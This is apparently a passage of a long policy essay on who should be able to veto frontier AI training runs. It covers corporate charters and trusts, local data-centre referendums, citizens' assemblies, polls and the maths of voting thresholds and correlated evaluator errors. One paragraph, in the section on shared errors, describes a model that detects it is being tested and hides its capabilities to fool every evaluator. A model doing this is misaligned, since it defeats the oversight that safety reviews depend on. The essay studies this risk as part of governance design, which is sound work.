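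No court overturned the board's decision, but the staff had a good alternative elsewhere, and without them the directors would have controlled a company that could do very little. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they replaced the board to stop a training run that most of the staff supported. OpenAI's committee may be better placed because it can halt one release without dismissing anyone, and few people would resign over a delay of a month or two.

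The dismissal also prompted OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. After the nonprofit used its power against the chief executive, the company tried to take that power away. The attempt failed because the attorneys general objected, whereas a private trust would have had to defend itself.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was easier to remove because it was in a company policy, not the charter. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The directors had to consult the trust before changing the policy, but they did not need its approval. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

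An entrenched version might have forbidden training above a certain level of capability until the trustees approved the safeguards, and required their consent to any change to the rule. The managers would then have had to persuade the trustees, who stood to gain nothing from going ahead, that pausing alone would do more harm than good. The trustees might have agreed, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals continue.

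### Seats for outsiders

Few detailed proposals would use an AI company's charter to give a foreign state or an elected public trustee a seat or a consent right. In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, but OpenAI never created one.

Anthropic's trustees come from outside the company, but its founders helped select the first ones, and the trustees choose their own successors. The closest thing to a representative of the world's people is the attorney general of Delaware, who speaks for the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. Her department identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". But only Delaware's voters elect her, and a Dutch citizen who thought she was neglecting humanity's interests could not make her act.

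A company could use existing legal tools to give outsiders a consent right. For example, it might issue a special share to a trust whose members are appointed by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and require the trust's approval before releasing model weights. OpenAI's Class N stock already works much like this but covers different decisions.

Getting a company to agree would be the hard part. The three countries could use their place in the chip supply chain to bargain for it, but the US government might block the arrangement as a form of foreign control. Like a golden share, the arrangement would also bind only the company that accepted it.

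A seat without a vote would be easier to get. An observer like Christiano hears about a dangerous plan before the company carries it out, which would give a foreign government time to use any leverage it had elsewhere. The company might worry about leaks, but it could limit the observer to safety matters.

Any foreign government that can buy $2 million of Anthropic's voting shares should already be able to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, which is a much weaker right than a veto. That stake is about one part in 650,000 of a company worth $1.3 trillion. The government would probably lose the suit, for the same reasons that the public purpose is weak.

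### Mistakes and incumbents

A charter that is hard to change protects bad rules as well as good ones. If a charter written in 2023 had listed specific safeguards, it might have forced Anthropic to spend its time on the wrong ones, because nobody could know then which would matter in 2026. Trustees can make mistakes too. Frazier calls choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

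The stockholders' override in the 2023 terms was meant to deal with this by letting a large majority of stockholders correct the trustees. Anthropic described the trust as a modest experiment, and argued that the required majority should grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Experience is a good reason to make a rule harder to change, but more powerful technology is a reason both for and against doing so, because it also increases the damage a mistaken rule can do.

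Entrenching the body that decides would be safer than entrenching the details of its decisions. A committee that must approve each release can change its decisions when new evidence arrives, whereas a FLOP limit in the charter would stay the same until enough shareholders voted to change it, even if better training methods had made it useless.

Entrenchment can also keep people in power after they stop deserving it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, which makes it slower to replace.

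Shareholders sometimes push a company to be more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about policy at its annual meetings. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders could not overrule him. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

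Anthropic's founders can answer that they split power among seven people, that their special share pays them nothing, and that they will eventually lose it. They also argue that they are unusually well suited to protect the mission. That may be true now, but it may not be in ten years, and the public shareholders could not remove them if it stopped being true.

The case for entrenching the trust is better, because its members have no financial interest in the company and it is supposed to restrain the people in charge. The founders' 50.1% adds less protection for the public, because the trust already chooses most of the directors. It prevents hostile investors from electing the other three, but it also gives the founders a large part of the votes they would need to overrule the trust.

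The trustees' one-year terms do little to make them accountable, because they vote on one another's replacements. Anthropic could let a court or an attorney general remove a trustee who neglected the mission. It could also require the trustees' consent before the founders and employees could overrule them, but it would then need another way to correct the trustees' mistakes.

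## Vetoes held by citizens

Citizens could hold a veto themselves, instead of having the trustees, ministers and inspectors in the earlier proposals act on their behalf. They could exercise it in a referendum, through an assembly chosen by lot, or through a law that keeps a prohibition in force until the public supports lifting it.

If an American company wanted to start a training run that many scientists consider dangerous, a government or a group of petitioners could ask all voters in a referendum whether to allow it. The result would be binding if the law behind the vote made it so. A government or an international body could instead convene a citizens' assembly, in which perhaps 150 randomly selected people would hear from experts, debate and make recommendations. An assembly can answer more open questions, such as how fast AI should advance, but governments usually treat its answers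 as advice.

If the law required public support, a training run would be illegal until its proponents showed that the public agreed. Nobody would have to convene anything to keep the ban in place. But the requirement would bind only if the law specified what counts as agreement.

### Votes on data centres

American voters have already used referendums to block part of the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on whether to restrict data centres, and nearly all of them chose to. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives a total of 41 measures, while Thornton and Ford, in *US midterms*, cite an analysis that found at least 45. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a tally by the election website Ballotpedia showing that 46 of the 47 measures decided by then had favoured tighter limits. Residents called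 more than half of the votes themselves, through citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

Some of these votes were full vetoes. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a company had proposed a gas power plant to supply a data centre next door, a project worth nearly $1 billion. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that almost 77% of voters approved a city charter amendment banning data centres. Voters in Piqua, also in Ohio, passed a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water. Only another public vote can lift the ban, which is a simple form of entrenchment.

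But all these measures block buildings. Training a model takes chips and electricity, and it doesn't much matter where they are, so a company can build in another town or country, or use a data centre it already has. The voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a measure written to address those worries applies equally to a data centre used for a dangerous training run and one used for video streaming.

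Even a statewide ban on large data centres could allow large AI training runs. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a constitutional amendment in 2027 to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site just under that limit could hold about 18,000 Nvidia H100s. At 40% of full speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's treaty draft would normally allow, in less than two days.

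Many local bans together could slow the whole industry by making computing capacity scarcer. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, wants an immediate moratorium on data centre projects until the state has stronger rules. But a moratorium would hold back harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones, and would push some construction to places where residents have less say.

The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Residents learned of a large project there in September 2025, and construction began less than a month later. They voted more than a year after that, and about three quarters rejected a measure meant to slow such developments. A councilman had warned that the developer might respond by trying to detach its site from the town, which would have cost Harwood tax revenue. The developer therefore had a good alternative to accepting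 the measure, and the project was already well under way when residents voted. Both problems would be worse for a referendum on a training run, because a run can move more easily than a building site and might finish before the vote.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly to help set the global pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), they argue that the heads of the leading companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would use a slowdown to get ahead.

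They compare this to the stag hunt from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts the others will stay.

Suppose two laboratories each get 4 if both slow down. A laboratory that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets nothing. A laboratory should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If there are five, and each is 90% likely to keep a promise to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

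Landemore and Tang conclude that the laboratories and governments need assurance more than coercion. Evaluators working inside the companies could report whether each one was keeping to the agreed pace. But evaluators hired by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly to serve as a witness that every side can believe. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier laboratories and national governments.

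The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the approach Landemore is known for, which combines random selection with reasoned debate. If a lottery gave everyone in the world an equal chance, an assembly of 150 would have about 27 Indians, 26 Chinese and 6 Americans. The Netherlands would average a third of a member, so about seven in ten such assemblies would have no Dutch citizen. This is fair to individuals, but it would give no extra representation to the countries with leverage over chips.

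Making the assembly independent would be harder than drawing its members fairly by lot. Organisers could not recruit randomly in China without the government's permission, and the Chinese members would have to go home afterwards. American officials might doubt that those members had spoken freely. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about an assembly that relied on American money or American AI models. If either side distrusted the assembly, it would not provide the assurance it was meant to give.

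The assembly's decisions would work by changing what each side expected of the others, so they could not stop a developer that wanted to race whatever its rivals did. Whether a developer wants to do that depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to the leading party, a shared slowdown is worth 6, and racing carries some chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Even if the leader is sure its rivals will hold back, it does better by racing if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 40%. In that case the situation is not a stag hunt, and reassuring the leader about its rivals only makes racing more attractive.

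Landemore had been more explicit about legal force a month earlier. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a "global constitution" for AI, which the public would help to write in stages:

- AI models would consult huge numbers of people online and produce a draft within months.
- People would then debate the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
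- If time allowed, countries would hold their own assemblies, ideally combined with referendums. A final global assembly, with the United Nations as its natural convener, could then approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

The result would not bind as a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing. That might persuade a country that depends on others for its chips, but it would matter less to the United States, which has most of the computing power that such deals would share out.

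Kevin Frazier, the law professor who commented on Anthropic's charter, proposes a national assembly with more force in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). A council of 100 representative Americans, selected at random for two-year terms, would train for three months and then choose three constitutions for AI models. A company would have to adopt one of them for any model it wanted to sell to the federal government. It could refuse and give up the contracts, so the council would have a consent right over what the government buys but not over what companies train.

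### What happened to the French proposals

France has tested how far a government will go in carrying out an assembly's decisions. When Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, he promised that its proposals would pass with "no filter". They were to go to a referendum, to parliament or straight into executive orders (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). The convention's 150 members spent nine months hearing experts with conflicting opinions and drafting measures with lawyers' help.

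Members of France's Citizens' Climate Convention approved 149 measures, and Macron committed himself to 146 of them, according to both *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), a paper by researchers who observed the debates, and the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. While officials were still discussing how to carry out the measures, the researchers reported that the promise of no filter looked doubtful.

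*Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) reports that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations unchanged and another 51% in a modified form. If these percentages refer to all 149 measures, about 30 were implemented unchanged, 76 were implemented with changes, and 43 were not implemented. The total of about 106 is more than many critics assumed but well short of 146. Some of the measures had not been part of French political debate before.

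The promise was weak partly because Macron could not keep most of it on his own. Parliament was free to amend any bill he sent it. The members also wanted referendums on changing the constitution. According to *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (Baumann, 2020), 85% of them backed a new clause on protecting the environment and fighting climate change. Macron agreed to hold a referendum on that clause, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

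Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives over rules. That is discouraging for an assembly on AI, since an order to delay a training run is a rule with powerful opponents. The government responded better to detailed recommendations, so an assembly that specified a limit and a date would probably achieve more than one that asked for caution.

The French members were also at a disadvantage because their proposals lapsed unless someone acted on them. An assembly on AI could avoid this problem if a law prohibited the largest training runs until the assembly approved them. If the government then did nothing, the prohibition would stay in force. To override the assembly, the government would have to change the law, which is harder than letting a proposal drop.

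### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Development would therefore stay prohibited by default unless the public supported it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the political left and right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

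Lifting the ban requires both conditions, so scientists and the public each hold a veto and could keep the ban in place even if the other group was ready to lift it. The one-sentence statement leaves the details open, and its vague wording probably helped attract such varied signatures. A law or treaty with the same conditions would have to define them much more precisely.

A citizen veto would first require a definition of the public. If only Americans counted, the rest of the world would again depend on American voters. If everyone in the world counted equally, a few large countries could outweigh the others. India and China have about 35% of the world's people. Suppose that 70% of people in those two countries supported lifting a ban on frontier AI development, and 40% of people everywhere else did. Then 50.5% of humanity would support lifting it, even though most people outside India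 and China were opposed. Requiring a majority in every country would prevent this but give each country a veto.

The law would also have to specify a poll, an assembly or a referendum, and set a threshold. "Strong" suggests more than a bare majority. In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system, and the government required 60% support in a referendum to adopt it. The proposal got 57.7%, so it failed despite majority support. Turnout matters too, since 60% support at 50% turnout is only 30% of eligible voters.

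Finally, somebody has to certify that the public has agreed. The government of the leading country could choose a convenient poll and declare the condition met, so an independent commission would be better, provided the law fixed the question and the threshold before anyone knew the likely answer. MIRI's treaty draft leaves this to the United States and China. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve training runs and calls for "strong democratic control" over any superintelligence, but its proposal doesn't provide for a public vote either.

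Voters can change their minds about most laws, but they might not be able to withdraw their consent to a superintelligence once it exists. Approval should therefore cover a particular system and safety plan, and expire if either changes before training begins.

### Why a poll is not consent

An opinion poll would be the quickest way to measure public support, and respondents to recent American polls favour caution. A discussion under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll from the Future of Life Institute, and Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) cites one from the Wall Street Journal. Two other polls asked about data centres.

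| Poll | Respondents | Subject, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | Americans | Not developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | Americans | The status quo of fast, unregulated development | 5% in favour |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | US public | Data centre development in their communities | 75% opposed |
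| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US voters | A new data centre in their community | 72% opposed |
| Wall Street Journal, cited October 2026 | Americans | Immediate federal regulation of AI | 57% in favour |
| Wall Street Journal, cited October 2026 | Americans | A pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place | 63% in favour |

Sampling error explains little of these majorities, since in a well-drawn sample of 1,000 people it would move a result of 64% by about three points either way. The wording is a bigger problem. The Wall Street Journal poll asked about a pause on both AI development and data centres, so the result does not show how many people would support pausing only one. The condition "proven safe" is also hard to reject, because few people would choose an unsafe superintelligence, and the phrase does not specify what would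 count as proof.

Agreement on a general aim can also hide disagreement about what to do. According to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but they disagree about the priorities and whom to trust with them. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) concludes that polls give only "broad indicators" of how people would judge a particular proposal.

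The Harwood vote shows that results can differ widely from such indicators. A campaigner there collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice what he needed, and national polls suggested that most people would share his view. He then lost heavily after the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against him. He also blamed the town's ballot description of his measure, saying that with that language "even I would've voted no".

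Even a perfectly worded poll would not amount to consent. People who answer a pollster know that their answer decides nothing, so they have little reason to study the question or consider what they would give up by refusing. Those outside the sample have had no chance to refuse. But polls are more useful for keeping a ban than for lifting one. If only 5% of people support the present course, it is safe to say that strong public buy-in is missing. A poll showing 65% support for building superintelligence would be much weaker grounds for allowing it, a step that might be irreversible.

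### Expertise, manipulation, speed and representation

Most citizens cannot judge whether a training run is safe, so *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that experts assess the technical risks while citizens decide which values matter and how much risk is tolerable. An assembly might decide, for example, that a run may go ahead only if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000.

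This works if the experts roughly agree. If some put the chance at one in a million and others at one in ten, the citizens' limit doesn't determine whether a run can go ahead, and whoever chooses the experts effectively holds the veto. It would help to bar a run from starting until most members of a balanced panel put the risk below the limit. A separate requirement for scientific consensus, like the one in the Statement, would also help.

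Companies would also try to influence the result. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 in November, Mother Jones reports. The group opposes the industry, so it is not a neutral source, but if the figure is even roughly right, the spending did not win many votes. Advertising might work better in a referendum on a training run, because voters can't check a company's claims about a model it hasn't trained yet the way they can check whether their electricity bill has gone up.

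An assembly is easier to protect from advertising, but its small size makes it more vulnerable to whoever selects and briefs its members. If 40% of the public opposes a training run, and opponents are twice as likely as supporters to accept an invitation, opponents will make up 57% of the assembly. Organisers can correct for this by asking people's views in advance and matching the assembly to the public, but they must be trustworthy for this to work.

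Using AI to run the consultation creates another way to manipulate it. Landemore acknowledges that models can distort what people tell them. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She proposes having several models check one another and letting human participants correct the result, but admits that a few companies would still control the models. Weinberg (2026), of Carnegie California, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such deliberation.

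Speed is a more serious problem for a veto over individual runs. The French convention took nine months, which is longer than many training runs. Companies can question people faster. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, but those users did not debate with one another or have to reach a decision.

A better reply is to consult citizens before the decision is urgent. They could set limits, leave officials to apply them in an emergency, and later review whether the officials stayed within them. Taking nine months to write such limits is acceptable, especially if the largest training runs are illegal in the meantime. That ban would give developers a reason to want the assembly to finish, although a government that feared a foreign rival might refuse to wait.

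None of the quicker methods would represent the world's people equally. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, about a ninth of humanity, and this excluded people without internet access. Landemore concedes that a text based on such users would have limited legitimacy, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This is a fair defence of a first draft of principles, but it does not justify approving superintelligence on the same basis, because the people left out might never get a chance to correct the decision.

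A permanent global assembly would be more representative. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting one up, with climate as its first subject. Neither this assembly nor the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make such deliberation central to international AI governance, has any power over a developer.

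Someone also has to defend an assembly's decision once its members have gone home. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour than to temporary groups selected by lot. Piqua's voters, for example, are a lasting public, and could punish the commissioners who had approved Meta's project because a year later the voters were still there and could still vote. A global assembly would need similar allies in the countries that build frontier AI, where voters can remove a government that ignores the assembly.

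## How many objections should be enough to block

Any group that holds a veto, whether a treaty council or a citizens' assembly, needs a rule for how many objections will stop a training run. Suppose nine countries share the decision, and all of them want to allow safe runs and prevent dangerous ones. Only one country objects to a run. It may have noticed a danger that the others missed, or it may have misread the evidence. If one objection is enough, the group will stop more dangerous runs, but it will also stop more safe ones.

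The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) analyse a similar trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine someone choosing a group's voting rule in advance. The more members have to agree, the less often the others can impose a decision that harms this person, and under unanimity they never can. But agreement also takes more time and effort, especially near unanimity, where the burden rises steeply because each member can hold out for better terms. The best threshold minimises the sum of the expected harm from others' decisions and the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

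Different decisions therefore need different thresholds of consent. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a town that wants to change the permitted use of a piece of land may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners, because the change could seriously harm them. Similarly, an AI project might set a high threshold of consent for releasing model weights and a low one for its budget.

*The Rule of Unanimity*, a later chapter of the same book, argues that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching a decision cost nothing. That makes sense for members who fear that others will harm them for their own benefit. It makes less sense for members who share a goal and may misjudge the facts, because a mistaken objection can stop a safe run even if the vote takes five minutes. Buchanan and Tullock do count agreements that never happen among the costs of deciding, but they attribute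 them to hard bargaining rather than honest mistakes.

### Nine members and one training run

Suppose each of the nine members judges independently. Each wrongly rejects a safe run 10% of the time and wrongly approves a dangerous one 30% of the time. If p is one member's chance of approving a run, the chance that at least k of n members approve it is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

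where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For a safe run p is 0.9, and for a dangerous one it is 0.3.

Under unanimity the sum has one term. The group approves a safe run with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%, and a dangerous one with probability 0.3⁹, or 0.002%. If six approvals are enough, as under the founders' condition in MacAskill's plan, the sum has four terms, for six, seven, eight and nine approvals. For a dangerous run these are 2.10%, 0.39%, 0.04% and 0.002%, and they add up to 2.5%.

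Requiring unanimous approval is safer, but it blocks 61% of safe runs. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm ratio, which is how many times worse it is to approve a dangerous run than to block a safe one. The last column of the table assumes that one proposed run in ten is dangerous.

| Approvals needed | Objections that block | Safe runs approved | Dangerous runs approved | Harm ratios for which this rule is best |
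|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 0.04 to 0.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 0.9 to 19 |
| 7 | 3 | 94.7% | 0.43% | 19 to 402 |
| 8 | 2 | 77.5% | 0.04% | 402 to 8,436 |
| 9 | 1 | 38.7% | 0.002% | above 8,436 |

Out of 1,000 proposed runs, 900 would be safe and 100 dangerous. Moving from six of nine to unanimity would block about 544 more safe runs and prevent about 2.5 more dangerous ones. Unanimity is better than six of nine only if allowing a dangerous run does more than about 215 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. But at that ratio, seven of nine is better than either, because it would prevent most of the additional dangerous runs that unanimity would, while blocking far fewer safe ones.

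Requiring unanimity instead of eight approvals out of nine changes the result only when exactly eight members approve. In this example, a run with eight approvals and one objection is 8,436 times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so it is worth blocking only if the harm ratio exceeds that. With two objections the odds fall to 402 to 1, and with three to 19 to 1. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves a general version of this rule.

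The size of the group also matters. MIRI's November draft requires both the US and China to approve a run. If each were as accurate as the members in this example, they would together approve 81% of safe runs and 9% of dangerous ones. Requiring approval from six of nine members would let through more safe runs and fewer dangerous ones, because nine independent judgements contain much more information than two.

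It also matters whether members vote to continue a run or to stop it. If six of nine members must vote to continue, a dangerous run will continue 2.5% of the time. If six must vote to stop, it will continue 27% of the time.

### Extinction, delay and the choice of threshold

Two people can agree about how often members make mistakes and still want different thresholds. Suppose a sceptic thinks that blocking a safe run costs $10 billion, and that the worst a dangerous run could do is cause a cyberattack costing $100 billion. The harm ratio is then 10, so the best threshold is six of nine. Damage on that scale is plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least $100 billion of damage or 50 deaths by the end of 2050.

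Now suppose a dangerous run would kill all eight billion people. The harm ratio would still depend on how much harm a delay does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. If blocking a safe run put off those cures by a year, about 62 million people would die in the meantime. The harm ratio would then be about 129, and the best rule would be seven of nine. For a month's delay, it would be eight of nine. Unanimity would be best only if the delay were shorter than about six days.

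These are extreme assumptions in both directions, since few training runs could either kill everyone or cure ageing. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Counting future generations gives a much higher ratio. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* discusses a figure of 10²³ future lives, which makes 62 million deaths negligible by comparison. But the essay argues that this figure should be left out of the calculation if AI systems would replace humanity, because the loss would then be confined to the people alive at the time.

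People also disagree about how many runs are dangerous. If one in fifty is dangerous instead of one in ten, unanimity beats six of nine only when the harm ratio is above about 1,170. If half are dangerous, a ratio of 24 is enough. Someone who believes in extinction risk and expects many dangerous runs therefore has two reasons to want few objections to be enough to block a run.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates cover the rest of the century rather than a single run, but they suggest that a group might reasonably raise its threshold if progress speeds up.

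Surveys of AI researchers do not settle which side is right. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports median answers of 5% or 10% to questions about human extinction in its 2023 survey. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most, and concludes that it was generally not an existential threat. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something more likely.

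Unanimity becomes more attractive if a developer can propose a blocked run again. If five votes on the same run were independent of each other, a unanimity rule would approve a safe run at least once 91% of the time and a dangerous one only 0.01% of the time. In practice, a member who misreads the evidence once will probably misread it again, so the developer would need to bring new tests or better safeguards, which a cautious member would want anyway.

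### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures in the table depend heavily on the members judging independently. If all nine governments rely on the same evaluators, an error in one report can mislead them all. Suppose the members follow a shared report on one run in ten, that the report is wrong as often as any single member, and that they judge the rest independently. Even if approval must be unanimous, they will then approve 3% of dangerous runs, about 1,500 times as many as if they always judged independently, because no member objects when all of them copy the same mistake.

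Li and Hai measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. They had 28 language models check facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to tricky questions, and collected 174,384 votes. Asking the same model repeatedly added little, because it tended to repeat its errors. Even models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means models with the same error rate always err together.

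If members share errors to this extent, adding more of them helps only up to a point. In a simple version of Li and Hai's model, a majority vote in an unlimited group still goes wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is one member's chance of being right, ρ is the error correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6, the group approves a dangerous run 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a single member. Governments might share fewer errors than language models do, but their evaluators may well use the same models to read test results.

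In Li and Hai's tests, choosing a threshold to suit how bad each kind of mistake would be accounted for 82% of the improvement over majority voting, and allowing for shared errors accounted for the rest. They tested only modest differences in severity, however, so the proportions could differ where extinction is at stake.

Shared errors can make unanimous approval a warning sign. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses how a model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Suppose one dangerous run in ten fools all nine members this way, while the members judge every other run independently. Then 2.8% of runs with nine approvals are dangerous, compared with only about 0.01% of runs with eight approvals and one objection, because the objection suggests that the model has not fooled everybody.

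Some members could have their own evaluators and a different set of tests, and unanimous approval could trigger an extra check. This would be more practical than rejecting a training run for the odd reason that nobody objected to it.

### Voting against one's own judgement

The voting rule may also change how members vote. Under unanimity, an objection changes the result only if the other eight members have approved. A member who thinks a run is dangerous might therefore reason that eight equally good judges are unlikely to be wrong, and approve it too. If everyone reasons like this, an approval no longer reveals much about what that member believes.

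Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found this problem in juries. Requiring a unanimous verdict to convict is supposed to protect innocent defendants, though it lets more guilty ones go. But if jurors vote strategically, unanimity can make both kinds of error likely. For an AI project, convicting an innocent person corresponds to approving a dangerous run.

The same reasoning applies to the nine members. If the harm ratio is 215, voting settles into a stable pattern in which a member who thinks a run is dangerous approves it anyway 27% of the time. The group still blocks 49% of safe runs, and it approves 0.16% of dangerous ones, about 80 times the share it would approve under honest voting.

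Under unanimity, strategic voting lets more safe runs through and reduces the expected loss from both kinds of harm by about 13%. Requiring approval from only seven of nine members, with honest voting, reduces it by about 75%. At this harm ratio, members would also have no reason to vote against their own judgement under the seven-of-nine rule, because an objection would be decisive only if two of the other eight members had also objected, which is good evidence of danger.

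People do behave somewhat like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made jury-like decisions. Under unanimity, many members voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less well.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends unanimity by adding features of real trials to the theory, such as communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Members of an AI project could similarly share their assessments before voting, so nobody had to guess what the others knew, but they might not share them honestly. Feddersen says in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. If evaluators published each member's test results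 before the vote, members would have less room to act strategically.

### The most optimistic and the most pessimistic

If nine developers can each carry out the same run without anyone's permission, only one of them has to approve it for it to happen. At the error rates in the example, each developer would go ahead with a dangerous run 30% of the time, but at least one of the nine would do so 96% of the time.

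Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is positive. Every estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and V is negative, the chance that somebody acts is

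1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of acting by mistake, but among five people there is a 58% chance that at least one does. The action happens because the most optimistic person decides, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits on his Australian land in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

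Requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic person then decides. An action with a true value of +1 will fail 58% of the time if any of five people can block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe UN Security Council vetoes as one source of this problem. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. Other governments could not easily tell whether this was an honest judgement about the common good or a defence of American interests. An AI project would face the same difficulty with its own vetoes.

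One remedy is for each person to assume that their decision will settle the outcome and ask what that implies about the others' judgment. Someone about to act alone should remember that everyone else has decided against it. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. Likewise, a veto-holder should hesitate before blocking a training run that everyone else supports. The same reasoning leads Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors to ignore their own evidence. This reasoning can reduce the harm from a bad rule, but a better threshold helps more.

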